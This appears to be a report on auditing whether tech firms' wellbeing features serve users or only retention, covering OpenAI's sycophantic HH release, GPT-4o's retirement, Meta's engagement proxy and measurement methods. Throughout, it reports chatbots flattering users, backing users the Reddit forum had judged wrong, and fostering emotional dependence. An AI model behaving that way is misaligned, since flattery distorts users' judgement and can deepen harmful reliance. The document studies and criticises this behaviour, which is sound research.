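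The welfare weight that the launch implies depends on what the decision-makers had heard. Suppose they expected HH to add $1 per user to lifetime value and thought that serious sycophancy would leave the average user $10 worse off. If the testers' doubts suggested a 20% chance of serious sycophancy, the expected harm was $2 per user, and launching HH implies a welfare weight below 0.5. If the decision-makers had heard only that the tone was a little odd and put the chance at 5%, the expected harm was 50 cents per user, and even a firm with a welfare weight of 1 would have launched HH.

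OpenAI finished releasing HH, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about its flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

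Withdrawing HH gave up whatever it had added to daily returns, but by then OpenAI was facing public ridicule, which might have hurt it more, so a firm interested only in lifetime value could have made the same choice. GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Those improvements also helped users, so keeping GG isn't clear evidence of a low welfare weight either.

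OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In making the decision, OpenAI was therefore weighing a measured gain in use against a few employees' impressions. Even a firm that cares a lot about its users is likely to underestimate a harm it hasn't tried to measure.

### From GPT-5 to Code Orange

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In effect, it promised to accept a commercial loss when user protection and lifetime value conflict. Its decisions over the next ten months give some idea of how far the commitment went.

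In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and giving advice suited to them. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found it much better in simulated crises, but less reliable when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

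OpenAI added other protections around the same time. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a system that could switch to a more careful model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. OpenAI had introduced the break reminders in August, but it gave no figures for how many people took a break or how the reminders affected return visits, so nobody outside the company can say whether they reduced use.

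The change to GPT-5 may well have done so. Some users found the new model cold. In October, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, Turley wrote that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Platformer also reported the goal. It wrote that ChatGPT's use had been flat since the summer, while Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Competition from Gemini could therefore explain some or all of the stagnation that Turley linked to the new model.

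A target for daily users doesn't show that OpenAI put growth ahead of welfare. A firm that believed its product was good for people would also want more of them to use it, and a newcomer counts towards the target as much as an existing user who visits more often. To judge the memo, an auditor would need to know what teams could change to reach the 5%, and whether anyone could veto a change that raised use but harmed users.

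Some of OpenAI's changes are public. In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could soon choose personalities such as "friendly" or "quirky", and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI says that people want different things from ChatGPT and that it should treat adults like adults. It had made a similar argument in April, before it needed to win anyone back. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* argued that a single default could not suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

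OpenAI does not appear to have abandoned the safer behaviour to win users back. It kept GPT-5 as the default, and said that an October update made the model better at recognising distress and calming conversations with distressed users. If GPT-5's restraint was reducing its daily users, keeping that restraint after finding out is some evidence that OpenAI puts some weight on users' welfare. But by November OpenAI was also facing five wrongful-death lawsuits, which could have made returning to a model like GPT-4o expensive, so a firm that cared only about money might have kept the restraint too.

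### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Altman said OpenAI would decide when to retire GPT-4o by watching how many people used it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

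OpenAI (2026) gave two main reasons in its announcement: its newer models now offered the warmth people had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But that percentage counts all users, including those who couldn't choose GPT-4o. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If one user in 20 could choose it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. The choice of denominator made GPT-4o look unpopular, the opposite of its effect on the figures for Instagram's Take a Break.

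To Vima also reports a reason that the announcement left out. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move people to safer alternatives. A judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the lawsuits had pushed OpenAI to act.

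By then, retiring GPT-4o was probably cheap. If 200,000 subscribers had relied on it and all of them had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year in revenue. Avoiding 13 more lawsuits at $4 million each would have saved $52 million. In August 2025, when many more people were attached to the model, OpenAI risked losing much more money by removing it, and it reversed the decision. People at the company said GPT-4o had helped to increase daily users sharply in 2024 and 2025.

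This sequence could suggest that OpenAI removed a risky model only once it could afford to, but a careful firm might well have phased the model out slowly too. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, and suddenly losing a confidant could be dangerous for someone like him. OpenAI says it restored the model partly because subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model. However, it restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, and people on the free tier could be just as attached.

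Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users tried to keep GPT-4o anyway by building their own versions through OpenAI's service for developers, where the model remained available. These users would not have had the protections OpenAI had added to ChatGPT.

| OpenAI's decision | Effect on use | Evidence of concern for users |
|---|---|---|
| Release HH, April 2025 | More daily returns in the test | Counts against it if decision-makers understood the testers' doubts |
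| Withdraw HH, April 2025 | Gave up the gain seen in the test | Weak, because of the public backlash |
| Make GPT-5 less validating, August 2025 | Probably lost some use, though Gemini was also growing | Some, because OpenAI kept the change |
| Add break reminders, August 2025 | Unknown | None without figures |
| Restore GPT-4o to subscribers, August 2025 | Protected use and subscriptions | Unclear, because sudden removal could also harm people |
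| Offer warmer personalities, from October 2025 | Probably meant to increase use | Depends on how the warmer versions affect people |
| Retire GPT-4o, February 2026 | Small loss | Weak, because of the lawsuits |

### Why people return to a flatterer

HH's test showed that people came back more often, but not why. Controlled experiments suggest that flattery was part of the reason. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. They were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all chosen because the forum had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

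The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. A firm that compared the two versions by return visits would probably choose the flattering one.

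The experiments measured whether people said they would return, not whether they actually returned. They also compared approval with disapproval, so some of the gap may come from people disliking a chatbot that criticised them. There was no neutral version because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval.

It is also hard to say how much worse off the flattered participants were. In the imagined disputes, a large group of strangers had judged their behaviour wrong, so growing more certain that they were right was probably a mistake. Nobody had judged the real disputes, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The harm may also fall mainly on the other person in the conflict, whom a measure of user welfare leaves out.

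In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. A friendlier tone changed neither how right people felt nor how willing they were to make amends, so OpenAI could make ChatGPT warmer without making its advice worse in this respect. But in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer and more personal chatbot made people more attached without any detectable benefit. An auditor who tested ChatGPT's "friendly" setting only for bad advice could miss the attachment.

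### The people who use ChatGPT most

In a trial on attachment, OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

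People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month. They also socialised less and showed more signs of compulsive use. These comparisons adjusted for people's starting scores. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of time, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used ChatGPT more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

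People given the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the assistant, against 4.35 minutes for text users. Among people who spent the same amount of time, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, although this advantage shrank with heavier use. A feature that increases engagement can therefore coincide with better outcomes. However, comparing people at equal usage doesn't measure the full effect of adding a voice, because the voice also changed how long people used the assistant.

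The trial can't show why people choose to return, because the researchers asked everyone to return daily. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary use. It used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. It found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

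This makes an average from an A/B test a poor guide to attachment. In a later sample, OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. Suppose an update doubled these users' visits and changed nothing for anyone else. If they already visited ten times as often as the average user, total visits would rise by 1.5%. A firm would welcome the increase and, unless it looked at heavy users separately, would not know where it came from.

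### What a return within six hours predicts

Firms are now trying to predict return visits before they show a model to any users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers, describes a system for an AI assistant that Meta has deployed. An A/B test of the assistant takes seven days, and Meta has more versions to compare than it can test.

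The system labels each past conversation 1 if the user began a new session within six hours, and 0 otherwise. A classifier learns to predict that label from the conversation and the assistant's reply. To evaluate a new version of the assistant, the researchers have it answer 4,832 fixed prompts, average the classifier's scores, and compare that average with the current version's. A formula then combines the difference with three other inputs to predict how engagement will change over seven days.

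The researchers fixed the formula before checking it against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. They used F1, a score that is high only if a method finds most of the real effects and raises few false alarms. The full formula scored 81.1% and never predicted an effect in the wrong direction. The classifier alone scored 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times.

All 31 of those errors came from comparisons between models of different capability. In these cases, the version whose answers seemed more likely to bring people back within six hours had lower engagement over the week. The formula corrected this mainly by accounting for which model was more capable. Between models of similar capability, it did not clearly improve on the classifier.

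The paper doesn't explain why quick returns misled the classifier, but people may be coming back to fix what went wrong. Suppose one assistant gets 90 tasks out of 100 right, and another gets 70. Suppose also that 20% of users whose task succeeded return within six hours with a new one, and 70% of users whose task failed return to try again. The better assistant gets 18 + 7 = 25 quick returns, and the worse one gets 14 + 21 = 35. By the end of the week, many of the users whose tasks failed may have given up on the worse assistant.

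Li and colleagues write that the six-hour label does not distinguish someone who returns because the assistant was useful from someone who returns "because it was not". Someone who asks how to bake a cake might come back for an icing recipe or to ask why the cake sank, and the label counts both visits the same. The seven-day measure doesn't solve this problem, because it also measures engagement. The researchers warn that a system tuned to engagement can reward needlessly long interactions, and say that their score should never decide a launch or stand in for user welfare.

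Even so, the score can influence what a firm learns. Meta's researchers use it to help decide which model versions and standing instructions to test in experiments. A version that gave people a complete answer and did not prolong the conversation might score badly and never reach an A/B test. An auditor who examined only launch decisions would then find no conflict case, because the firm would have screened out the version before any launch decision. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could discard versions that would have helped users, and recommend that people review the lowest-ranked ones.

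### Written rules and the results behind them

OpenAI launched HH even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. A written policy shows what a firm says it wants, but it constrains a launch only if someone measures whether the model complies and has the authority to stop the release if it doesn't.

OpenAI also has a stated policy on reliance. In August 2025, it wrote that ChatGPT should ask questions and help someone weigh whether to break up with a partner, rather than tell them what to do. This may protect people from handing important choices to a chatbot. But asking questions also tends to make the conversation longer than giving an answer would, so the rule may increase engagement. To see whether the rule helps users, OpenAI would have to ask them later whether they were satisfied with their decisions, and compare them with people who had received a direct answer.

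Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that developers rarely collect that kind of evidence. They argue that retention targets reward continued use even when people would be better off with less. They want every provider to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term wellbeing, using measures such as regret and progress towards people's own goals. Users could choose a "coach" that challenges them, and they could overrule it, which avoids much of the objection about paternalism. But if uptake were as low as for Instagram's optional break reminder, the people most drawn to flattery would probably never turn the mode on.

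OpenAI and Meta have published less than an auditor would need. OpenAI has released estimates of how many users show signs of distress or attachment, and Phang and colleagues made their classifiers' instructions public, so other researchers can apply them to conversations they have permission to study. But OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't include the size of HH's effect on daily returns or any example of an earlier launch that the company blocked over a model's behaviour. Meta's researchers report how accurately they can predict engagement, but they mask the experiments and withhold the formula's coefficients. Neither company's account includes changes in both return visits and users' welfare from the same test.

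## Which measurements tell the two apart?

Most of the thousands of figures available to an auditor with full access to a firm's test results would not help separate user protection from lifetime-value optimisation. A figure helps only if a different purpose, or a different effect on users, would probably have changed it. Suppose 80% of purely commercial firms and 90% of firms that also care about their users would report higher retention from their wellbeing features. An auditor who starts with even odds and then sees retention rise should move only to odds of nine to eight that the firm cares about its users.

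Some measures are about equally consistent with user protection and lifetime-value optimisation. Others show whether a feature helped users. A few, mostly from internal documents, show what the firm was trying to do.

### Figures that fit either purpose

A change in time spent in an app is consistent with both user protection and lifetime-value optimisation. Less time can be good or bad for the firm, depending on how the product earns money, and for users, depending on what they do instead.

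A high return rate is no easier to interpret. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Slingshot's mental-health chatbot, Ash, for four weeks. People who used Ash on more days reported better functioning at the end, on measures such as sleep and life satisfaction, even after the researchers adjusted for users' starting levels. *Living with AI Companions* found the opposite pattern among people who used companion chatbots. Neither study assigned use at random, and some of the Ash researchers work for Slingshot. Still, an auditor couldn't tell from a high return rate alone which pattern applied to an app.

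Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said it is hard to get satisfaction scores other than four or five on a five-point scale. YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of praise in between. A rising score also doesn't distinguish user protection from lifetime-value optimisation, because a purely commercial firm would want satisfied customers too.

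The share of users who kept a feature on excludes everyone who never turned it on, so it can be high even when few people use the feature. More than 90% of teenagers who turned on Instagram's Take a Break kept it on, but only 1.8% of teenagers used it.

### Adoption and the effect on everyone

The adoption rate avoids this problem because it counts all eligible users. To calculate it, an auditor needs the setting for every eligible account, including those of people who never heard of the feature. The auditor can then work out how much the feature reduces average use:

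**fall in average use = adoption rate × cut among adopters × (adopters' earlier use / average use)**

Suppose 2% of users switch on a time limit and cut their time by 20%. If they had been average users, average time across all users falls by 0.4% (0.02 × 0.20). On an app that people use for an hour a day, each adopter spends 12 minutes less per day, but the average reduction across all users is about 14 seconds. If the adopters had been using the app three times as much as the average user, average time would fall by 1.2%. A firm that advertises the 20% and a critic who quotes the 0.4% can both be accurate, because the first figure covers only the people who use the feature and the second covers everyone offered it.

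People who choose to set a limit might have cut down anyway, so the effect on everyone offered the feature is better evidence of cause. A firm can measure this effect by offering the feature to a random half of its users and comparing that whole half with the other. Dividing the difference by the share who used the feature gives the effect on those users, provided the offer didn't affect people who were offered the feature but didn't use it. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, use fell by 16% among everyone offered the limit tool, and 89% of them used it, so the cut among those users was about 18%. If only 2% had used it, the same tool would have reduced average use by less than 0.4%.

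Low uptake doesn't prove that people don't want a feature. Open Terms Archive's *Built to fail* criticises Meta for citing low uptake when it dropped end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages. Instagram users had to opt in to encryption, whereas WhatsApp has had it on by default since 2016, so low uptake was a predictable result of the design. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them.

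A firm can also inflate adoption by giving everyone a limit so generous that they never reach it. An auditor should count only binding limits, those that actually stop people. In their original paper, Allcott and colleagues report that 78% of participants set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks.

### What changed, and where the time went

An auditor can use an A/B test to check whether a feature meant to reduce late-night scrolling does so, but the test has to measure how serious the behaviour is as well as how common it is. In 2020, for example, Instagram found that recent product changes had made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

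A firm can meet a narrow target without helping anyone. If the target is fewer sessions longer than an hour, a reminder that makes people close the app and reopen it a minute later will look like a success.

Time saved in one app may also go to another. If someone cuts 20 minutes from a video app and spends 12 of them on a rival, the substitution rate is 12 / 20, or 60%. Measuring it requires data from the whole phone and ideally a diary of time spent offline. In *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2025) blocked Instagram or YouTube on participants' Android phones and tracked how they used the time. They spent some of it on several other kinds of app, but a substantial part went to activities away from screens.

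Giving up one product can even reduce the time people spend on similar ones. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) describes an experiment in which 580 people gave up Facebook for four weeks while 1,081 others served as controls. Those who gave it up also spent less time on other social media.

After a social media ban, regulators can check whether children switch to AI chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported no statistically significant change in children's use of them. That is mildly reassuring, but a ban with limited impact frees little time for children to spend on chatbots.

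*SwitchTube* (2026) shows how a result can be hard to interpret when a study doesn't measure substitution between apps. It compared the time people spent in three versions of an experimental app for watching YouTube videos, but didn't measure how much they still used YouTube. People may have spent less time in the version most like YouTube because they already had YouTube. A company could exploit the same gap by moving users from the app under investigation to another app it owns.

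### Regret and willingness to pay

Researchers measure regret by asking people afterwards whether they wish they had spent the time differently. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used an AI model to analyse 34,000 smartphone screenshots and link what people did to what they later regretted. Instagram users tended to start with posts from people they followed, then drift towards recommended posts from strangers. They were more likely to regret staying when the app had chosen the content. The study distinguishes regret about what someone watched from regret about how they came to watch it, so people can regret an evening spent on videos they thought were excellent.

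Anderson and colleagues recommend voluntary follow-ups with chatbot users days or weeks later, when users have had time to see how the advice turned out. Because the follow-ups are voluntary, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The regret rate can also fall while the number of regretted sessions rises. If someone regrets three of ten sessions one week and four of 20 the next, the rate falls from 30% to 20%, but they regret one more session.

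Willingness to pay to limit one's own use is the most money someone would give up to keep a restriction on themselves. Researchers can measure it by offering people a series of choices between the restriction and increasing sums of money, then noting where each person switches to the money. Allcott and colleagues used this method to get their figure of $4.20 for three weeks of the limit tool. They also offered people a choice between a fixed payment and a bonus for using their phones less. About 24% said they valued the bonus more because they wanted an incentive to cut down. People who wanted restraint on one measure tended to want it on the other, which makes it less likely that the answers were random.

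The same approach could help separate addictive features from merely engaging ones. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. An auditor could ask users on Sunday whether they want autoplay for the coming week, and how much money would change their minds.

People who underestimate temptation will offer less for a limit than it is worth to them. In the experiment, the control group used the apps about six minutes a day more than they had predicted. Richer people can also pay more, and adolescents may see no need for a limit. A high offer is evidence in favour of the limit but against the app, because people pay for help only with something they find hard to control.

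### Life outside the app

Some benefits and harms appear only outside the product, for example in sleep or contact with friends. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks, and fewer than 4% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

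The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). They also saw more people in person, without working noticeably more or less. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing did not change detectably.

In a study that tested giving up AI assistants altogether, account age predicted how much people's loneliness fell, but daily time spent with AI did not. An auditor who looked for harm only among the heaviest daily users might therefore have missed it. A break reminder would presumably have a much smaller effect than giving up assistants.

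Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group also reported using AI less than the other group. Usage records showed no significant difference, though only about half of the participants shared them and they covered only ChatGPT. The mismatch is still a reason not to rely on self-reported use where logs exist.

Ease of leaving can be evidence of both effect and motive. One measure is the share of people who finish cancelling or deleting an account within a day of starting. An auditor can calculate this from the firm's logs, or use test accounts to compare the steps needed to leave with the steps needed to join. For companion apps, the farewell test also examines how the chatbot replies to a goodbye.

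When people can leave a product easily, retention is better evidence that they want it. The firm also loses some customers by making it easy to leave, so doing this without legal pressure is a small sacrifice. But someone who can cancel in two taps may still lose their photos and friends, and a firm can improve its score by steering people towards a "pause" that keeps the account open. If 100 people start to cancel and 60 finish, the auditor needs to ask the other 40 whether they changed their minds or gave up.

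### Why broad wellbeing barely moves

Ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of two points, this shift is less than a tenth of a point. Life satisfaction depends on health, money, work and family, and a new ranking usually changes only part of what people see in one app.

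Even leaving a platform has a small average effect. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) ran experiments before the 2020 American election in which people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041. If a reminder cut Facebook use by a tenth and had a tenth of the effect, it would improve the index by 0.006 standard deviations, and detecting that would take over 430,000 people in each group.

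The required sample follows from a short calculation. Suppose a test has n people in each of two groups and measures an outcome in standard deviations. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n), which is the typical size of the error due to chance. By convention, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, which statisticians call 80% power, the true effect d must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all. Solving d = 2.80 × √(2/n) for n gives:

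**people per group = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²**

| True average effect (standard deviations) | What might produce it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Leaving Facebook for six weeks | 4,400 |
| 0.05 | An unusually strong ranking change | 6,300 |
| 0.01 | An effect of 0.10 on one user in ten | 157,000 |
| 0.002 | An effect of 0.10 on the 2% who use a feature | 3.9 million |

Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, an effect one fifth as large needs 25 times as many people. Surveying everyone before the test reduces this number, because the analysis can adjust for their earlier answers. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment cuts the required sample by 64%, so an effect of 0.05 needs about 2,300 people per group. Repeated surveys helped Zhao and colleagues detect a change of 0.10 with just over 300 people in each group.

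### What a null result leaves open

Suppose a firm tests a break reminder on 1,000 people per group and finds no difference in wellbeing. The margin of error is about 0.09 standard deviations in either direction, so the reminder could have improved wellbeing more than leaving Facebook did, or reduced it by just as much. The result rules out only effects larger than the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the product is harmless or that the reminder was a sham. A firm that reports "no significant harm" should also report how much harm the test could have missed.

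A larger sample solves only part of the problem. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that small effects in experiments where people quit social media are weak evidence against the theory that social media has damaged teenagers' mental health. Someone who has learned to compare herself constantly with others may keep doing so after three weeks away, so quitting might not reverse the harm. Three years away might also have a larger effect than three weeks. And a teenager who quits alone is still exposed to the habits and worries of friends who haven't quit.

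Felton doesn't claim that this proves the theory, and suggests randomising whole groups, such as schools, to capture effects that spread between people. This requires more participants than randomising individuals, because pupils at the same school resemble each other. If schools have 500 pupils and 2% of the variation in wellbeing is between schools, the test needs about 11 times as many pupils. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would then take about 69,000 pupils in 138 schools for each arm of the test.

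### Narrow harms and the people most exposed

Auditors usually learn more by measuring a specific harm among the users likely to suffer it than by measuring an average across all users. As Cunningham and colleagues note, a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. If a feature improves wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations for one user in ten and does nothing for the rest, a test on all users needs 157,000 people per group, while a test on only the affected users needs 1,570.

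Exploratory analysis by Allcott, Stroud and Tucker suggests that the benefit of leaving Facebook came from people over 35, and the benefit of leaving Instagram from women under 25. Auditors should name such groups before seeing the results, because testing 20 unrelated subgroups at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result even for a feature that has no effect.

An auditor can measure how much harmful content the most exposed 5% of users see. Suppose 95 people out of 100 see one disturbing post a week and the other five see 41 each. A filter that removes every disturbing post for the 95 reduces the average by almost a third but does nothing for the five. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that was designed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the most exposed 5% rather than by the average user.

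The auditor should choose these users from records made before the test, then compare those who have the feature with those who don't, because people who had an unusually bad week tend to have a better one next, whatever the firm does. Exposure would also appear to fall if the firm narrowed its definition of "disturbing".

Surveys can reveal experiences that a firm's automated classifiers miss. According to Reuters' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026), nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 told Meta that they had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see. About 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Detecting a fall from 8% to 7% would take about 11,000 teenagers per group, which is easy for Instagram. But if a harm affects one user in 10,000, even detecting that a feature had halved its rate would take about 470,000 people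 per group, which only the largest platforms could manage.

Chatbots need further checks because their behaviour can depend on the user. *When Chatbots Accommodate* found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks and, in exploratory comparisons, probed less when users reported more depression, anxiety or loneliness. An audit that sends every chatbot the same fixed prompts would miss this.

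### How firms can game a wellbeing score

A firm can improve its survey score by changing the question. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that asking whether a post makes you angry often gets a significantly different answer from asking whether it would make people angry. They also said that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question it can use to justify a controversial change. A firm can also choose its wording to protect users. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation.

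A firm can also improve the score by surveying only the people who remain. Suppose 1,000 users rate their wellbeing at six out of ten on average, and 200 of them, who average three, leave the app. Surveying the remaining 800 gives an average of 6.75, though nobody feels better. Users will also tend to give happier answers just after an enjoyable session than the next morning.

An auditor can prevent most of this by fixing the question, timing and sample before the test, and by surveying everyone assigned to each group, including those who have left. A firm could still train its product to raise the chosen score, so the auditor should keep a second measure that the product team doesn't use as a target.

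### Measures of motive

These measures of effect don't show what the firm intended. The most useful evidence of motive is how the firm defined success before it saw the results, so an auditor needs the launch plan and the team's goals, with dates. A low target can make a weak feature look successful. George Volichenko, for example, says his team at Instagram met its goal for a break reminder that hardly any teenagers used. The Next Web reports that his manager told him to announce the adoption findings as improvements to the tool.

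A firm can write a good success metric and then ignore it, so the auditor should check whether the metric ever changed a decision. The documents that would show this may be hard to obtain. Volichenko told the jury that Instagram routinely marked as confidential legal communication almost anything it wouldn't want the public to see. This is one former employee's testimony, and Meta had not responded to it publicly when The Next Web reported it.

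An auditor can estimate a firm's welfare weight from its stopping threshold, which is the loss at which the firm plans to withdraw or reconsider a feature. If a firm believes a feature is worth $10 to each user and would withdraw it once it cost the firm more than $1 per user, its welfare weight is about 0.1. The auditor has to establish what the threshold was for, because one like TikTok's 10% for its teenage time limit might only trigger a check for errors. A firm can also set a generous threshold when it knows the feature's losses will never reach it.

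Defaults are useful evidence when a firm has tested a feature both on and off by default. The auditor needs both sets of results and the reasons for the choice. If the firm believed that having the feature on by default would help users more, but left it off to protect revenue, that is evidence that it gives user welfare little weight. But a firm may also leave a feature off because most people dislike it, or switch it on because the law requires it. A firm can also get credit for a default that users dismiss with one tap.

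| Measure | What an auditor can learn from it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Whether use changed | Whether users benefited, or why the firm acted |
| Return rate | Whether people came back | Whether they came back because the product helped them |
| Satisfaction score | Whether users liked the product when asked | Whether it was good for them |
| Share who kept a feature on | Whether adopters tolerated it | How many people it reached |
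| Adoption rate | How many eligible users had it on | Whether it worked, or whether others would have wanted it |
| Effect on everyone offered it | How much the offer changed the average | How much it helped the people who used it |
| Change in the targeted behaviour | Whether the feature did its stated job | Whether the problem moved elsewhere |
| Substitution | Where the time went | Whether the new activity was better for the user |
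| Regret | Whether users endorse their own use afterwards | Harms they don't notice |
| Willingness to pay for a limit | How much people want help with self-control | The needs of people who underestimate temptation |
| Off-platform outcomes | Whether daily life changed | Which part of the product was responsible, if people gave up all of it |
| Ease of leaving | How far retention reflects choice | What people lose by going |
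| Broad wellbeing | Whether there was a large average effect | Small effects, or severe harm to a few |
| Harm among the most exposed | Whether the feature reached those at greatest risk | Its effect on everyone else |
| Success metric | What the firm set out to achieve | Whether the metric influenced decisions |
| Stopping threshold | How much the firm was prepared to lose | Whether the feature helped anyone |
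| Choice of default | Whether the firm accepted the cost of wide use | The motive, if the law required it or it cost nothing |

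## How would an auditor reach a verdict?

An auditor would start by turning the firm's claim about a feature into predictions that the results could contradict. Suppose a video app introduces a pause after midnight for users under 18, and the firm says it will help them sleep. If it does, fewer teenagers should be watching at two in the morning, the heaviest night-time users should cut down the most, and they shouldn't just switch to another app. To investigate motive as well as effect, the auditor can predict how the firm would have developed the pause if it only wanted to keep customers. It would probably have tried several versions and kept the one that brought the most people back the next day, whether or not they had slept.

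### From a claim to a set of conflict cases

The auditor then estimates how the firm expected the pause to affect lifetime value, including the cost of building it. A $5 million project for an app with 50 million users costs 10 cents per user, before counting any change in their behaviour. If the firm expected the pause to pay for itself, the auditor doesn't count it as evidence of the firm's motive, but still checks whether teenagers sleep better.

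A list of launched features will contain few conflict cases. The auditor also needs the proposals the firm rejected, delayed or weakened, along with any profitable changes that would have hurt users. A firm that weakens a proposal is choosing between two versions. Suppose the full pause would have cost the firm 60 cents per user and been worth $3 to each user, but the firm shipped a version that cost 10 cents and was worth $1. It turned down $2 of benefit per user to save 50 cents, which implies a welfare weight below 0.25. An auditor can treat a delay in the same way, counting only the costs and benefits for the months of delay.

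Firms ship some costly protections for legal reasons or for publicity, and an auditor can sometimes identify these by when they were introduced. Isola compared the yearly risk reports that large platforms publish under the Digital Services Act in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*. TikTok's 2023 report listed ten risks, none of them about excessive use. Its 2024 report added a category for online wellbeing, a few months after the European Commission opened proceedings that covered addictive design. Isola thinks the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

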